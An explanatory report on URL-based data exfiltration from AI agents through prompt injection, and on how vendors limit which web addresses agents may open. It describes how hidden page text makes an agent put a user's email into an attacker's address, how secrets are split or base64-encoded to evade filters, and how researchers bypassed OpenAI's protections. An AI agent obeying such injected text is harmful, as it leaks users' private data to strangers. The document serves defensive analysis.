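# Limits on the web addresses AI agents may open: the legitimate tasks they break and the confirmation prompts that replace them

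## Why opening a web address can give away data

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. One of the most common tools opens web pages. Someone who asks an agent to compare hotels expects it to search, open results, follow links and come back with an answer, and usually doesn't look closely at the pages it visits. The same agent may also have access to private material, such as past conversations, a stored profile of the user, an inbox or work files.

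An agent requests a page by sending the page's address to the computer that hosts it, and the address can contain private data. Outsiders have found ways to trick agents into putting private data in an address. Companies that build agents, including OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore limit which addresses an agent may open or require the user to approve some of them first. These limits also interfere with ordinary work, because many legitimate addresses contain information about the user. The limits differ between companies, and people who frequently see approval prompts may not keep reading them.

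### What an address carries

A web address, or URL, is the text that a browser or agent uses to request a page. In `example.com/hotels/search?city=Lisbon&nights=3#reviews`, the domain, `example.com`, identifies the server, and the path, `/hotels/search`, identifies something on that server. The parameters after the question mark are named values that tell the site what to return, here a city and a number of nights. The part after the `#` marks a spot within the page. A scheme, nearly always `https`, goes before the domain and sets the protocol. Mozilla's *What is a URL?* compares a URL to a postal address, with the domain as the town, the path as the building and the parameters as the apartment number. The browser or agent sends the server everything except the part after the `#`.

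A web address can carry data in its path as well as in its parameters. Paths once matched real folders on a disk, but Mozilla explains that they are now mostly an abstraction that each server can interpret in its own way. A hotel site could use `example.com/hotels/Lisbon/3` instead of parameters, and an attacker could put stolen data in the path in the same way. Microsoft (2025) also describes attacks that put stolen data in the subdomain, the label in front of the domain, after encoding it in base64, which turns readable text into what looks like random characters. A filter that inspected only the text after the question mark would miss data in the path or the subdomain.

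Whoever runs the server can keep the requests it receives. Apache's *Log Files*, the logging manual for a common web server program, describes an access log that records every request the server processes. A standard entry gives the requester's network address, the time, the requested path and parameters, a code for the outcome, and the size of the reply. A fuller format adds the page the visitor came from and the identifying information the browser sends. The log also includes failed requests, so someone collecting data this way does not need a real page at the address. The data is exposed even if the agent discards the reply, because the server has already received the web address.

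Site owners mostly use such logs to count visitors and find faults. But addresses are a poor place for secrets even when everyone is honest. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026) point out in *The HTTP QUERY Method*, a new internet standard, that software is more likely to log an address than the body of a request, and that addresses also end up in bookmarks. Their standard defines a type of request that moves the query into the body. That helps against a third party's logs along the route, but not against an attacker who owns the receiving server and can read the body as easily as the address.

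A web address can also hold a lot of data. The general web standard that Reschke and colleagues cite recommends support for at least 8,000 bytes, enough for more than a thousand English words. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the developer documentation for the tool its Claude models use to open pages, gave a limit of 250 characters when the Claude 4.6 models were the newest it covered. A name, an employer and a street address would still fit. Anthropic also warns developers there that publishers may retain any parameters they receive.

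### How a stranger gets an agent to send it

A person who types a web address decides what goes into it, but a language model may write the address an agent opens, and what the model writes depends on everything it has just read. Prompt injection exploits this dependence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it as instructions placed in external content to make a model do something the user did not ask for.

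The weakness comes from how these systems assemble their input. When a user asks for a summary of a page, the software combines the page's text with the request and passes both to the model, which may treat a sentence from the page as an instruction. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models cannot reliably judge the importance of an instruction by its source. Microsoft notes that attackers can hide such instructions in white text on a white background or in non-printing characters, and can place them in emails and shared documents as well as web pages. Attackers are already trying this on the open web. Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The same method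 can be used to obtain data.

For the leak itself, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives a schematic address:

`attacker.example/collect?data=<something private>`

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a page. A hidden paragraph on the page claims that an assistant must first open a particular web address, with the user's email address filled in after the equals sign. The model treats this as part of the task. It finds the email address in the conversation and writes out the completed web address, which is called a constructed address because the model composed it instead of copying it whole from somewhere. When the model opens the address with its page-opening tool, the attacker's server logs the request, including the email address. The agent then writes a good summary. Security researchers call this kind of data theft URL-based exfiltration.

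Willison lists three things this kind of attack needs: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker can influence, and a way to send data out. A tool that only reads web pages can send data out, just as an email account or upload button can, because reading a page means sending its address.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving an agent the fixed request "summarize this page", putting private data in its context, and hiding a hostile instruction in places such as the page's title and description tags. Over 480 runs, the agent sent the data out about 89 percent of the time. That rate is weak evidence about current commercial products, because the model was a small open one, Qwen2.5 7B, with almost no protective instructions and the secret in plain view. Another result probably applies more widely. Checks that looked only at the agent's final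 answer missed 95 percent of the successful leaks, which is unsurprising because the leak is in the request and the answer can show no sign of it. Lan and colleagues also tried splitting a secret across several requests, which cut their measure of leakage in a single request by 73 percent. A filter that searches each address for a whole secret would then find only fragments.

Stronger models resist such attacks more often. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT refuses most of the attempts it knows of to make the model pass on secrets, though one email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing. In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) got Claude to send his name, home town and employer to a server he controlled through the addresses it opened, in a chat that looked innocuous. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability.

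The main reason to limit addresses is that nobody can reliably catch the hostile text. OpenAI compares spotting a well-made injection to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, and it considers deterministic detection of injections an unsolved research problem. A fixed rule about outgoing requests can give a deterministic guarantee, at least for the routes it covers, but it doesn't stop the injection itself. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page for an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's outgoing requests, warns that hostile text can still reach the model and spoil its answers.

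### A useful address can look just like a leak

OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, another help page, gives an example that involves no attacker. A user asks where to find cars to buy nearby. ChatGPT has information that the user lives in London and offers a link to `example.com/car_search/London`. The link is what the user needs, but opening it reveals the user's city to the car-search service.

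The car search address has the same structure as the `attacker.example` address. Both have a domain the user may never have heard of, some fixed text, and a slot that the model has filled with a fact about the user. One puts the fact in the path and the other in a parameter, but either site could have done the opposite. The fact in the car search is not obviously more harmless, since a home town was among the things Paul extracted.

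The two addresses differ in who wanted the data sent, and to whom. The user asked for cars nearby and would presumably agree that a car site has to know the city, but only the attacker wanted the email address to go to `attacker.example`. The address itself doesn't show who wanted the data sent. The words `attacker` and `collect` are there to help the reader, and a real attacker would surely register a name that sounded like a car search. OpenAI says that a third party can lie to ChatGPT or give it malicious instructions, and that clicking the link ChatGPT then produces sends data the user would not have wanted to share.

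A user may also want to share some data but not all of it. A search for a nearby clinic needs a postcode but not the patient's name, so a model that adds the name leaks data even if no attacker is involved.

A rule based on the form of an address will miss some leaks or raise false alarms, which are blocks or prompts triggered by harmless actions, and most likely it will do both. Vendors instead use proxies for intention that software can check. Anthropic checks where the agent got the address, and OpenAI checks whether an independent crawler has already seen that exact address on the public web.

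### Fetches, navigations and links to click

It also matters how the request comes about, because that decides whether a person has any chance to stop it.

When an agent fetches a web address, its software requests the contents without a click from the user. The user may see a brief note that the agent is reading a page, or nothing. The user's own browser can also make a request that gives away data. If an injected instruction makes the model include an image in its answer, with the user's data in the image's address, the browser requests that address to display the image. Microsoft lists this among the known ways to steal data with no action by the user.

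An agent navigates when it operates a browser and moves from page to page, as a person would. OpenAI checks navigations in its browser, Atlas, the same way it checks addresses that ChatGPT opens elsewhere. Even if the user is watching the screen, the browser has already sent the address by the time the page appears.

A link that the agent only displays, like the London link, normally sends nothing until the user clicks it. The user can check the address first, but may not recognize the data in it if it is encoded as a long base64 string. The security firm PromptArmor points out that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram can load link previews automatically, so a link in an agent's message can leak data before anyone clicks. It found that the open-source agent OpenClaw was exposed to this by default when people used it through Telegram.

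A confirmation prompt lets the user allow or refuse a single action before it happens. It makes a fetch wait for the user, as a clickable link does. How much protection this adds depends on how users decide whether to allow the fetch.

### What the limits disturb, and three answers

Limits on addresses interfere with three everyday operations. One is following a link on a page the agent has opened, such as a link from a press release to the full report. The model only has to copy the address, but whoever wrote the page chose it.

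An agent may also need to put the user's data in an address to do its task. For a hotel search, for example, the address may contain the city, dates and number of guests the user gave.

An agent may also call a web service that takes parameters. Reschke and colleagues give a typical call, `/feed?q=foo&limit=10&sort=-published`, which requests up to ten entries matching a search word, sorted by publication date. They note that putting queries in addresses makes every possible combination of inputs a separate resource. Even a modest service has too many valid addresses to list in advance, and most will never have appeared on any page.

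Vendors have three answers to an address they cannot vouch for:

- Block it: the software refuses the request and the agent has to manage without, which is how Anthropic treats addresses that Claude has composed itself.
- Ask the user: a dialog like the one OpenAI shows in ChatGPT warns that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation, and the user decides.
- Let software judge: an automated check weighs each action in place of the user, as in the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which Willison reports became the default on most plans in August 2026, though the published comparison with human reviewers tested dangerous commands and not links.

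## Blocking addresses the agent was not given

One way to stop an agent from leaking data in a web address is an origin rule, which lets the agent fetch only addresses that the user typed or a search returned. The software refuses all others, including any the model wrote itself, without asking the user.

Blocking URLs the agent was not given works against the basic attack because the attacker doesn't yet know the data they want. A hostile page can supply the first part of a URL, such as `attacker.example/collect?data=`, but the agent has to add the user's email address. If the agent can open only complete URLs that somebody else has already written, the URL containing the email address fails the check and no request is sent.

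The best argument for refusing outright is that the protection doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Hostile text on a page may persuade the model to try an address, but ordinary code outside the model checks that address against the ones the agent was given, so the text can't change the result. The user doesn't have to notice a base64 string in a long address or stay attentive through dozens of confirmation prompts.

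A refusal also works when nobody is there to answer a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), developers have been able to run Claude on a schedule since June 2026 through Managed Agents, a service for running it as an autonomous agent. Anthropic's *Tools*, the guide to those agents' tools, lists the tool for opening web pages as on by default. A developer can require confirmation for each use, but a job that runs overnight would then wait until someone responded. With a refusal, the agent gets an error and continues with whatever else it can do.

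The obvious cost is that the same check refuses a hotel search that the model has correctly filled in with the user's dates.

### How Anthropic's rule works

Anthropic applies an origin rule to Claude's web fetch tool. The fullest account is in Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of the developer documentation as it stood in November 2026. A fetch goes like this:

1. A developer includes the tool in a request to Claude. Anthropic's servers, not the developer's software, will do the fetching.
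2. Claude decides that the task needs a particular page and writes out its address.
3. The software checks whether that address has already appeared in a permitted part of the conversation.
4. If it has, the software retrieves the page and adds its text to the conversation. Any addresses in that text become permitted too, so the agent can go on to open links from the page.
5. If it hasn't, Claude receives an error called `url_not_in_prior_context` and continues without the page.

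The permitted sources are the user's messages, the results of earlier web searches and fetches, and the results of client tools. Client tools are those the developer's own software runs, such as a lookup in a customer database.

Claude can't open an address that has appeared only in its own output or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. A developer who wants Claude to open a company's help pages has to put their addresses in a user message. Anthropic also excludes addresses that have appeared only in the results of its other server-side tools, including code execution, where Claude writes and runs programs, and the MCP connector, which links Claude to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard.

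Excluding code execution follows from the rule's purpose, since a program that Claude writes can print any address. Excluding connectors is harder to explain. Claude may open an address from a web page it has fetched, even though a stranger may have written the page, but not the same address from a company document that arrives through a connector.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article that contains the hidden instruction from the earlier example. Once Claude has fetched the article, `attacker.example/collect?data=` is in the conversation, so Claude could open that address unchanged. The attacker would then learn that an agent had read the page, but not who the user is. The address with the email filled in appears only in Claude's own request, so the tool blocks it. Anthropic doesn't specify how closely two addresses must match, though Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, presumed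 that the tool looks for an identical string.

Search makes the rule less restrictive than the list of exclusions suggests, because it can supply many of the addresses an agent needs. If a user asks for the README file of a named software project without giving an address, Claude can search for it and open the result. Search helps only with pages that a search engine can find.

A refusal can also be easy to miss. Anthropic returns the error to Claude, not the user, inside a response otherwise marked as successful. A developer who monitors only for failed requests won't see it. Unless Claude mentions the error, the user may get a less complete answer without learning that a page was missing. With a confirmation prompt, the user at least knows that a request is on hold.

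Managed Agents had no such rule until October 7, 2026, when Anthropic extended it to them, saying the aim was to reduce data theft. Their version accepts addresses from fewer sources, excluding attached documents and the output of tools that run commands or read files. The developer can still allow an excluded address by sending it as the text of a user message. This is easy in a live session but harder in a scheduled one, where the developer may not know the addresses in advance.

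The rule also covers only the fetch tool. A managed agent can run commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and those commands may be able to reach the network. A separate network setting controls which hosts the sandbox can contact. If a developer relied on the origin rule and left the sandbox's network access unrestricted, the agent could still reach outside hosts by running commands there.

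### Secrets, length and destinations

An address from a permitted source can still contain information that shouldn't be sent out, such as a password in a link returned by a tool. Anthropic therefore also refuses addresses that appear to contain credentials, such as passwords or the API keys that programs use to identify themselves. It makes an exception if the credential appears in the system prompt or in the text of a user message. If Claude has seen the credential only in a tool's results, the fetch fails with a different error, `url_not_allowed`.

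This check treats a password in the system prompt as one the developer meant Claude to use, whereas the origin rule doesn't treat an address there as one the developer meant Claude to open. The check only looks for text that resembles a key or password, so it would miss the personal details that Paul extracted from Claude. It will presumably also raise some false alarms, because many harmless links contain long random-looking codes.

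The 250-character limit on addresses is unchanged, and a longer address produces the error `url_too_long`. This adds little protection against attacks that the origin rule already stops, but if a constructed address got through, the limit would restrict how much data one request could carry. It also applies to addresses that the user pastes in.

The June 2026 English edition of the page lists the same three permitted sources and the same length limit, but it doesn't mention the credential check or a way to switch sources off, so both are apparently newer. In that edition Anthropic also warned that some risk remained and advised developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that wasn't sensitive. Developers concerned about data theft could turn the tool off, cap the number of fetches or restrict it to known safe domains.

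A developer can restrict the domains a request can go to as well as applying the origin rule, which depends on who wrote the address. Since October 20, Anthropic has also let an organisation's administrators set a domain list for everyone or turn off web fetch. In Managed Agents, every address, including any that a site redirects the agent to, has to pass both the organisation's list and the agent's own.

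Willison considers a list of allowed domains much stronger protection than the origin rule, as long as nobody can use a listed domain to collect data. He says domains that meet this condition are tricky to find. A large, reputable site may well host pages or forms that strangers control. A short list also rules out most open-ended research, because the user doesn't know in advance which sites will have the answer.

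### Whose addresses count as the user's

Willison wrote about web fetch on the day it appeared in September 2025. He at first hoped it would open only addresses from the user's prompts, and was disappointed to find that it also accepted addresses from other sources.

His objection depends on what a "user message" is. In a chat app, it is normally what the person typed, but to a developer it is a field in the request that the software can fill with anything. An app that summarises email might put the user's request and the full text of an email into the same message. Every address in the email would then count as one the user supplied, even if the email came from a stranger. Client tool results have the same problem, since a tool that reads an inbox returns whatever people have sent.

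Willison still thought that the ban on addresses Claude constructs itself gave the most protection against common attacks, which need the model to put private data into an address. That seems right, because although a stranger's email can make an address permissible, the stranger has to write that address before knowing the data. The objection matters more for developers who think the rule limits Claude to places the user chose.

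He also tested the consumer Claude app, which had the same limits, and concluded that nobody could use the tool there to steal data. Paul's later attack suggests that he was too confident.

The newer `url_sources` setting deals with part of the objection. Anthropic lets developers switch off each permitted source, and for tools they can do so selectively:

| Setting | Addresses it controls | Choices |
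|---|---|---|
| `user_input` | Those in user messages | All or none |
| `client_tool_results` | Those in results from the developer's own tools | All, none, only named tools, or all except named tools |
| `server_tool_results` | Those in earlier search and fetch results | All, none, or a choice between search and fetch |

Anthropic illustrates the setting with a client tool called `run_code`, which runs programs Claude writes and returns whatever they print. If Claude writes a program that prints an address, the address comes back in the tool result and is permitted by default. The developer can list `run_code` as an exception so that its output no longer makes addresses permitted. Other tools may need the same exception, because even an error message can quote text Claude wrote.

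"Only" is safer than "except" for an agent whose tools change often. With "except", any tool the developer adds later counts as a source until somebody remembers to exclude it, whereas with "only" it doesn't count until somebody includes it.

For client tools, `url_sources` deals well with Willison's concern. It helps less with user messages, because `user_input` can't separate what the person typed from what the app pasted in. Turning it off would block the stranger's addresses, but also the user's. A developer could avoid this by putting only the person's own words in user messages and passing emails through a client tool whose results are excluded as a source of addresses. If search and fetch results are excluded as well, Claude can open only addresses that the user typed, which is roughly what Willison had hoped for. But Claude then couldn't open its own search results, which would make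 it useless for most research.

All three settings default to accepting everything. Willison's objection therefore still applies to any developer who leaves them alone.

### OpenAI's exact-address rule

OpenAI adopted a similar rule in 2025, after the security company Radware reported an attack on ChatGPT's deep research feature, which searches and reads sources at length before writing a report. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) describes how one email could make the feature send out data from the user's Gmail inbox, typically as parameters added to a web address.

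The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so a company whose employee used ChatGPT couldn't have seen them with its own security software. The vendor may be the only party that sees such a request before it goes out, which is a practical reason for the vendor to enforce such a rule.

OpenAI responded by stopping ChatGPT from changing addresses. Zvika Babo, the Radware researcher, said that ChatGPT would open addresses only "exactly as provided" and would refuse to add parameters even when explicitly told to. By his description, ChatGPT would also have refused an ordinary request if, for example, a user gave it a weather service's address and asked it to add a city.

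Babo found a way around the rule and reported it in September 2025, and OpenAI tightened its protections in mid-December. Blocking constructed addresses had still helped, since it closed the direct route that the first attack had used. But a rule can reliably stop ChatGPT from altering an address without stopping every leak through addresses. OpenAI now also checks whether an address is already public, and asks the user about it if it isn't.

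### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's strictest limit is Lockdown Mode, which stops ChatGPT from browsing the live web. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT can then read only cached pages, which are copies OpenAI already holds, so browsing sends no live request outside the company's network. A stranger's server may still receive requests for permitted addresses under an origin rule, but under Lockdown Mode it receives none from browsing, whoever wrote the address.

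In Lockdown Mode, OpenAI turns some features off entirely where it can't give a strong guarantee of this kind. Deep research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, are both off. ChatGPT also can't download files for analysis or retrieve images from the web. In Canvas, OpenAI's workspace for writing and code, users can normally approve network access for code that ChatGPT has written. Lockdown Mode replaces that confirmation prompt with a refusal, presumably because a user misled by hostile text might approve the request.

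Lockdown Mode still lets ChatGPT access private data, including its memory of the user and files people upload. Of Willison's three conditions for data theft, the mode mainly restricts the ability to send data out.

The user loses a lot in this mode. Search results may be missing or out of date, so someone who asks about tonight's hotel prices could get last week's prices or no answer. OpenAI states that the mode is not intended for everyone. When it announced the mode in February 2026, it had in mind a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and considered it unnecessary for most users. In June it began offering the mode to personal accounts too, including for times when someone is willing to give up features for more protection. OpenAI presumably has a good idea of how much people use these features, and its decision to leave the mode optional suggests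 that it thinks most users would find the loss too great.

Even this setting has gaps. It doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In organisation-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically turn off connected apps, and administrators have to decide which ones are safe enough. OpenAI advises them not to let apps write data anywhere an attacker might see it, and says the setting can't guarantee that no data will escape. In November 2026 TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers at the security company Check Point had found a way to bypass the setting. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

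People with personal accounts can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, making one decision for the whole conversation instead of one for each address. They are likely to do this just after the mode has stopped them doing something, and without knowing which pages ChatGPT will read next.

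## Opening public addresses and asking the user about the rest

Outside Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads the live web, but OpenAI limits it with a public-index rule. The agent may fetch an address automatically only if an independent crawler, a program that discovers pages much as a search engine does, has already seen that exact address on the open web. OpenAI calls any other address unverified, and either the agent has to find another way to do the task or the user has to decide whether to open the link.

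OpenAI defends the rule on the grounds that the crawler has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data, so it can't have picked up a user's secrets from ChatGPT. An address the crawler has recorded therefore probably doesn't contain this user's private data. The `attacker.example` address with somebody's email address filled in would fail the check because the crawler wouldn't have recorded it.

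Whether ChatGPT asks the user before opening a page does not depend on the site's reputation. An attacker can publish an ordinary page at `attacker.example/welcome` and wait for the crawler to find it. ChatGPT may then open the page without asking, though the attacker learns little from the visit alone.

Anthropic's origin rule requires an address to have appeared in the conversation, while OpenAI checks whether a public crawler has seen it, and the results can differ in ordinary work. A model may remember the address of a software project's README file from its training. Claude can't open that address until the user or a search supplies it, but ChatGPT can if the crawler has seen the page. The results are reversed for an emailed link that contains a code unique to the recipient. Claude may open the link by default if the developer's own tool returned the email, but a public crawler would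 normally never have seen it.

### From leaking images to a public index

The rule grew out of a flaw in how ChatGPT displayed images. In April 2023 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, told OpenAI that hostile text could make ChatGPT leak data from the conversation through an image's address. Rehberger recalls in his post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that OpenAI showed little interest in fixing it. He reported the same flaw in Microsoft's Bing Chat, and in May 2023 Microsoft stopped the chat from loading outside images in general.

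According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, in December 2023 ChatGPT's web app began sending each image address to a service called `url_safe`, which classified it as safe or unsafe before the app displayed the image. Commenting on that post, Willison (2023) found this a bit weird, since OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside domains instead.

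Checking each image lets harmless pictures through, but how well this works depends on the criteria, which OpenAI didn't publish. Rehberger found that `url_safe` accepted one image on his own site and rejected another whose address differed by a single letter. He guessed that OpenAI might be looking addresses up in Bing's search index, and hoped that a language model wasn't making the decision alone. ChatGPT's iPhone app didn't have the check.

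At some point `url_safe` was also trusting whole domains. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, Rehberger says he found that one was a large cloud-storage domain, where any customer can open an account and read the log of requests to that account, so an attacker could collect data there about as easily as on a private server. He reported this and other gaps in October 2024, and some were still open when he published the attack the following year. He asked OpenAI to tighten the list of trusted domains, make it public, and let business customers manage their own.

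OpenAI changed `url_safe` around August 2025, and Rehberger reports that this stopped the attacks he had demonstrated. OpenAI's December fix for the gap Babo had found also relied on an index. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026), the fix lets ChatGPT open a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it in the chat.

On January 28, 2026, nearly three years after the first report, OpenAI published the general rule in a post and a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Rehberger learned from the paper that his guess about Bing was wrong and that OpenAI uses its own index.

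### What happens to an unverified link

Before ChatGPT fetches an address, OpenAI's software checks whether it is in the index. If it is, ChatGPT loads the page or image. As Rehberger understands it, an address the user types into the chat also counts as safe for the rest of that chat.

If there is no match, the software either directs the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning. OpenAI doesn't explain what determines which one happens. A warning requires the user to stop and make a decision. Without one, the user may never learn that ChatGPT skipped a source, as can happen when Claude receives an error.

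The warning is a dialog titled "Check this link is safe". According to the dialog, the link isn't verified and may share data from the conversation with a third-party site. The address appears below, with options to copy or open the link. OpenAI advises users who notice something odd not to open the link and to ask ChatGPT for another source or a summary instead.

Copying the link is no safer than opening it if the user then pastes it into a browser, because that sends the same data. Pasting it back into the chat to ask whether it is safe could also be risky. If Rehberger is right about typed addresses, ChatGPT might then treat the link as one the user had supplied.

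Users can also easily misread "not verified" as a sign of danger. A hotel search for particular dates will usually be unverified, because nobody has published that combination of city, dates and guests. The dialog shows the same general warning for this harmless search as it does for a theft.

In March 2026 OpenAI described the mechanism, which it calls Safe Url, slightly differently. In this account, Safe Url is meant to detect when information that ChatGPT learned in the conversation would go to a third party. It then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. If the user is shown the full address, they can read data in plain text but not encoded data, and OpenAI doesn't mention decoding it.

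According to the same account, the check also covers navigations and bookmarks in Atlas, and searches and navigations in deep research. It presumably covers bookmarks because a bookmark the agent saved would send its data later, when the user opened it. ChatGPT's apps, like Canvas, run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks the user for consent.

OpenAI says it aims to prevent potentially sensitive data from leaving silently or without appropriate safeguards. Asking the user allows the hotel search to go ahead, which an outright refusal would prevent. But if the user approves the attacker's link, the data leaves even though every part of the mechanism has worked as intended.

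How much work the rule disrupts depends on how often harmless links fail the check, and there doesn't seem to be a public figure for this. OpenAI describes the cases in which Safe Url intervenes as rare, but it is discussing attacks that have got past ChatGPT's training, so "rare" may not describe how often ordinary users see the dialog. Someone who mainly reads news articles through ChatGPT should seldom see it, while someone who checks prices or timetables could see it often. OpenAI says ChatGPT also asks the user about every link on sites that have asked OpenAI not to catalogue them.

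### What a public address can still reveal

OpenAI claims only that the check keeps an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. A page at a public address can still mislead the user or contain hostile instructions for the agent.

The rule can't fully prevent leaks, because the choice of which public address to open can reveal information. Suppose the car-search site has a page for every large city and the crawler has seen them all. ChatGPT could open the London page without asking the user, and the site would learn that somebody was looking for cars in London. Rehberger thinks it is still straightforward to leak small amounts of information in this general way, and he reports that OpenAI discusses the weakness in its paper. The rule therefore probably protects a long password better than a home city, which has fewer possible values and may already have its own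 page.

Rehberger suggests keeping a copy of each fetched page for a few minutes, so that a repeated request never reaches the site's server, or refusing to open the same address twice in one session. Either would limit how much an attacker could learn from repeated visits. He hadn't tested whether OpenAI already does this.

Rehberger is also concerned that the check protects only the features that use it, and he expects that some of OpenAI's developers may not know it exists. OpenAI had already left it out of the macOS and iPhone apps once. Even so, he calls the new version a significant improvement that makes attacks more complex.

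### Why OpenAI rejected lists of trusted sites

A simpler rule would list well-known sites and let the agent open any address on them. OpenAI objects partly because many legitimate sites have redirects, which forward a visitor from one address to another. An attacker can sometimes use a redirect on a trusted site to send a request to their own server, and software that checked only the first domain would allow it.

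This problem seems fixable, because software can stop at each redirect and check the new destination. In *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, Shilkov (2025) inspected the behavior of Anthropic's coding agent and found something similar. The agent automatically followed redirects within the same host, but if a page redirected to a different host, it returned the new address to Claude, which had to make a separate request.

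Checking redirects would not have helped with the cloud-storage domain that Rehberger found, because the request went directly to a trusted domain and the attacker could read the log. OpenAI's post doesn't include this example, but it is at least as good an argument against trusting whole domains as redirects are.

OpenAI also objects that a strict list would produce frequent warnings and false alarms, because people visit far more than a handful of popular sites. It warns that this can train people to click through prompts without thinking. It gives no data for this, and most of the direct evidence comes from coding agents and browser warnings, not link prompts.

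The same worry applies to OpenAI's own dialog. The public-index rule avoids a prompt for an article on an obscure site, but will probably lead to one when someone searches for a hotel on specific dates on a popular booking site. A list of trusted sites would do the reverse. Which rule interrupts people more depends on whether they mostly use the agent to read published pages or to look things up with their own details, and OpenAI does not compare the two rules.

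OpenAI's advice to users is also in some tension with its rule. In its January post, OpenAI presents the rule as a move away from asking whether a site can be trusted. Yet on its help page, it tells people facing an approval request to review the destination website and make sure they trust it. Users therefore have to make the kind of judgement that OpenAI considered insufficient for its software. They have the advantage of knowing what they asked for, but they can't easily tell whether the site redirects elsewhere or who reads its logs.

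### Approving a site once

Other products ask about the site, so one answer can cover many addresses. In Manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code asks before it fetches a page, and the user can choose not to be asked again for that domain. Claude Code saves this choice with the project's files, so it also applies in later sessions on the same project. The software enforces the rule, and the model can't override it. However, sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode, where this prompt doesn't normally appear.

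If an agent compares hotel prices for twenty dates on one site, a public-index rule that requires confirmation for each unverified address could produce twenty prompts, while Claude Code in Manual mode would need to ask only once. If the agent instead reads one well-known article on each of twenty sites, the public-index rule would produce no prompts, and Claude Code could ask up to twenty times.

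With fewer prompts, each approval covers more. Once the user has approved a domain, Claude can put any data into addresses there without a further prompt, because the saved rule matches only the domain. The rule normally also lets commands in Claude Code's sandbox reach that domain. Anthropic offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show the user everything it would allow. A domain name arguably meets that standard, but it doesn't show the user the full addresses that Claude will write later.

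Anthropic's Chrome extension, which lets Claude operate the user's browser, has grouped decisions differently. According to the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, when the user has chosen to approve actions manually, Claude in the classic side panel turns the user's request into a plan that lists the websites it would use. One approval covers the whole list, and Claude needs further approval before using any other site.

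Having the user approve the list before Claude reads any web pages seems helpful, because a hostile page can't have influenced the list and a later request for an unlisted site should stand out. Anthropic has dropped the plan in the newer side panel, which runs as part of its Claude Cowork product. There, Claude by default reviews actions automatically and asks the user only when needed. With manual approval, it asks before each action.

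Even on an approved site, the extension prompts the user before it downloads a file, grants an authorisation or enters potentially sensitive information into a page. The user would therefore see a prompt before Claude typed a home address into a form. The guide doesn't mention information that Claude puts in a web address, which the site receives without Claude typing anything into a page.

Microsoft has adopted the kind of list that OpenAI rejected. Its *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025), which accompanied a preview of an agent in the Edge browser, describes a default list of curated sites to which the user could add others. Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot* describes three current settings. Light lets the agent act on most sites without asking, Balanced asks about unfamiliar sites, and Strict asks about every site. Microsoft recommends Balanced but lets users decide how many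 prompts to accept.

The answers available in these products differ mainly in whether the user can avoid being asked again:

| Prompt | Choices | What a lasting approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's link dialog | Copy the link or open it | No lasting choice shown |
| Claude Code in Manual mode | Allow once, allow the domain from now on, or refuse | Fetches from that domain in the same project |
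| Claude in Chrome, manual approval in the newer panel | Allow all for this website, allow this time only, or deny | Most actions on that site |
| Copilot in Edge | Always allow, allow once, or cancel | Repeated actions on that site |

Microsoft's workplace version of Edge moves much of this decision from the person doing the task to the company's IT department. *New in Edge for Business* (2026) announced a limited preview in which the agent works on approved sites under IT control. An administrator can consider a site in advance, without the pressure of an unfinished task, but can't foresee every site an employee will need.

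Edge also asks the user whether to continue when a second model detects signs that the agent has drifted from its task. In Microsoft's example, the prompt warns that `en.wikipedia.org` "might not be related to this action". Users can probably judge relevance more easily than safety, since they know what they asked the agent to do. But an attacker's site can look relevant, as a fake car-search site would to someone shopping for a car. The check could also easily raise false alarms, since many ordinary tasks might involve looking something up on Wikipedia.

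### Chrome's public-address check

Google applies a check much like OpenAI's to the Gemini agent in its Chrome browser. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes a fixed check that allows an address the model writes only if it is known and public, because other addresses could leak private information. Parker doesn't describe a dialog that lets the user approve an address that fails the check.

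Refusing to open an address may be less disruptive in a browser than in a chat app, because the agent can click and type. For a hotel search, it could presumably open the site's public front page and fill in the form, and the site would then build the address itself. The hotel site still receives the city and dates. A separate control stops the agent from typing them into an unrelated site by having another model judge whether each new site is relevant to the task.

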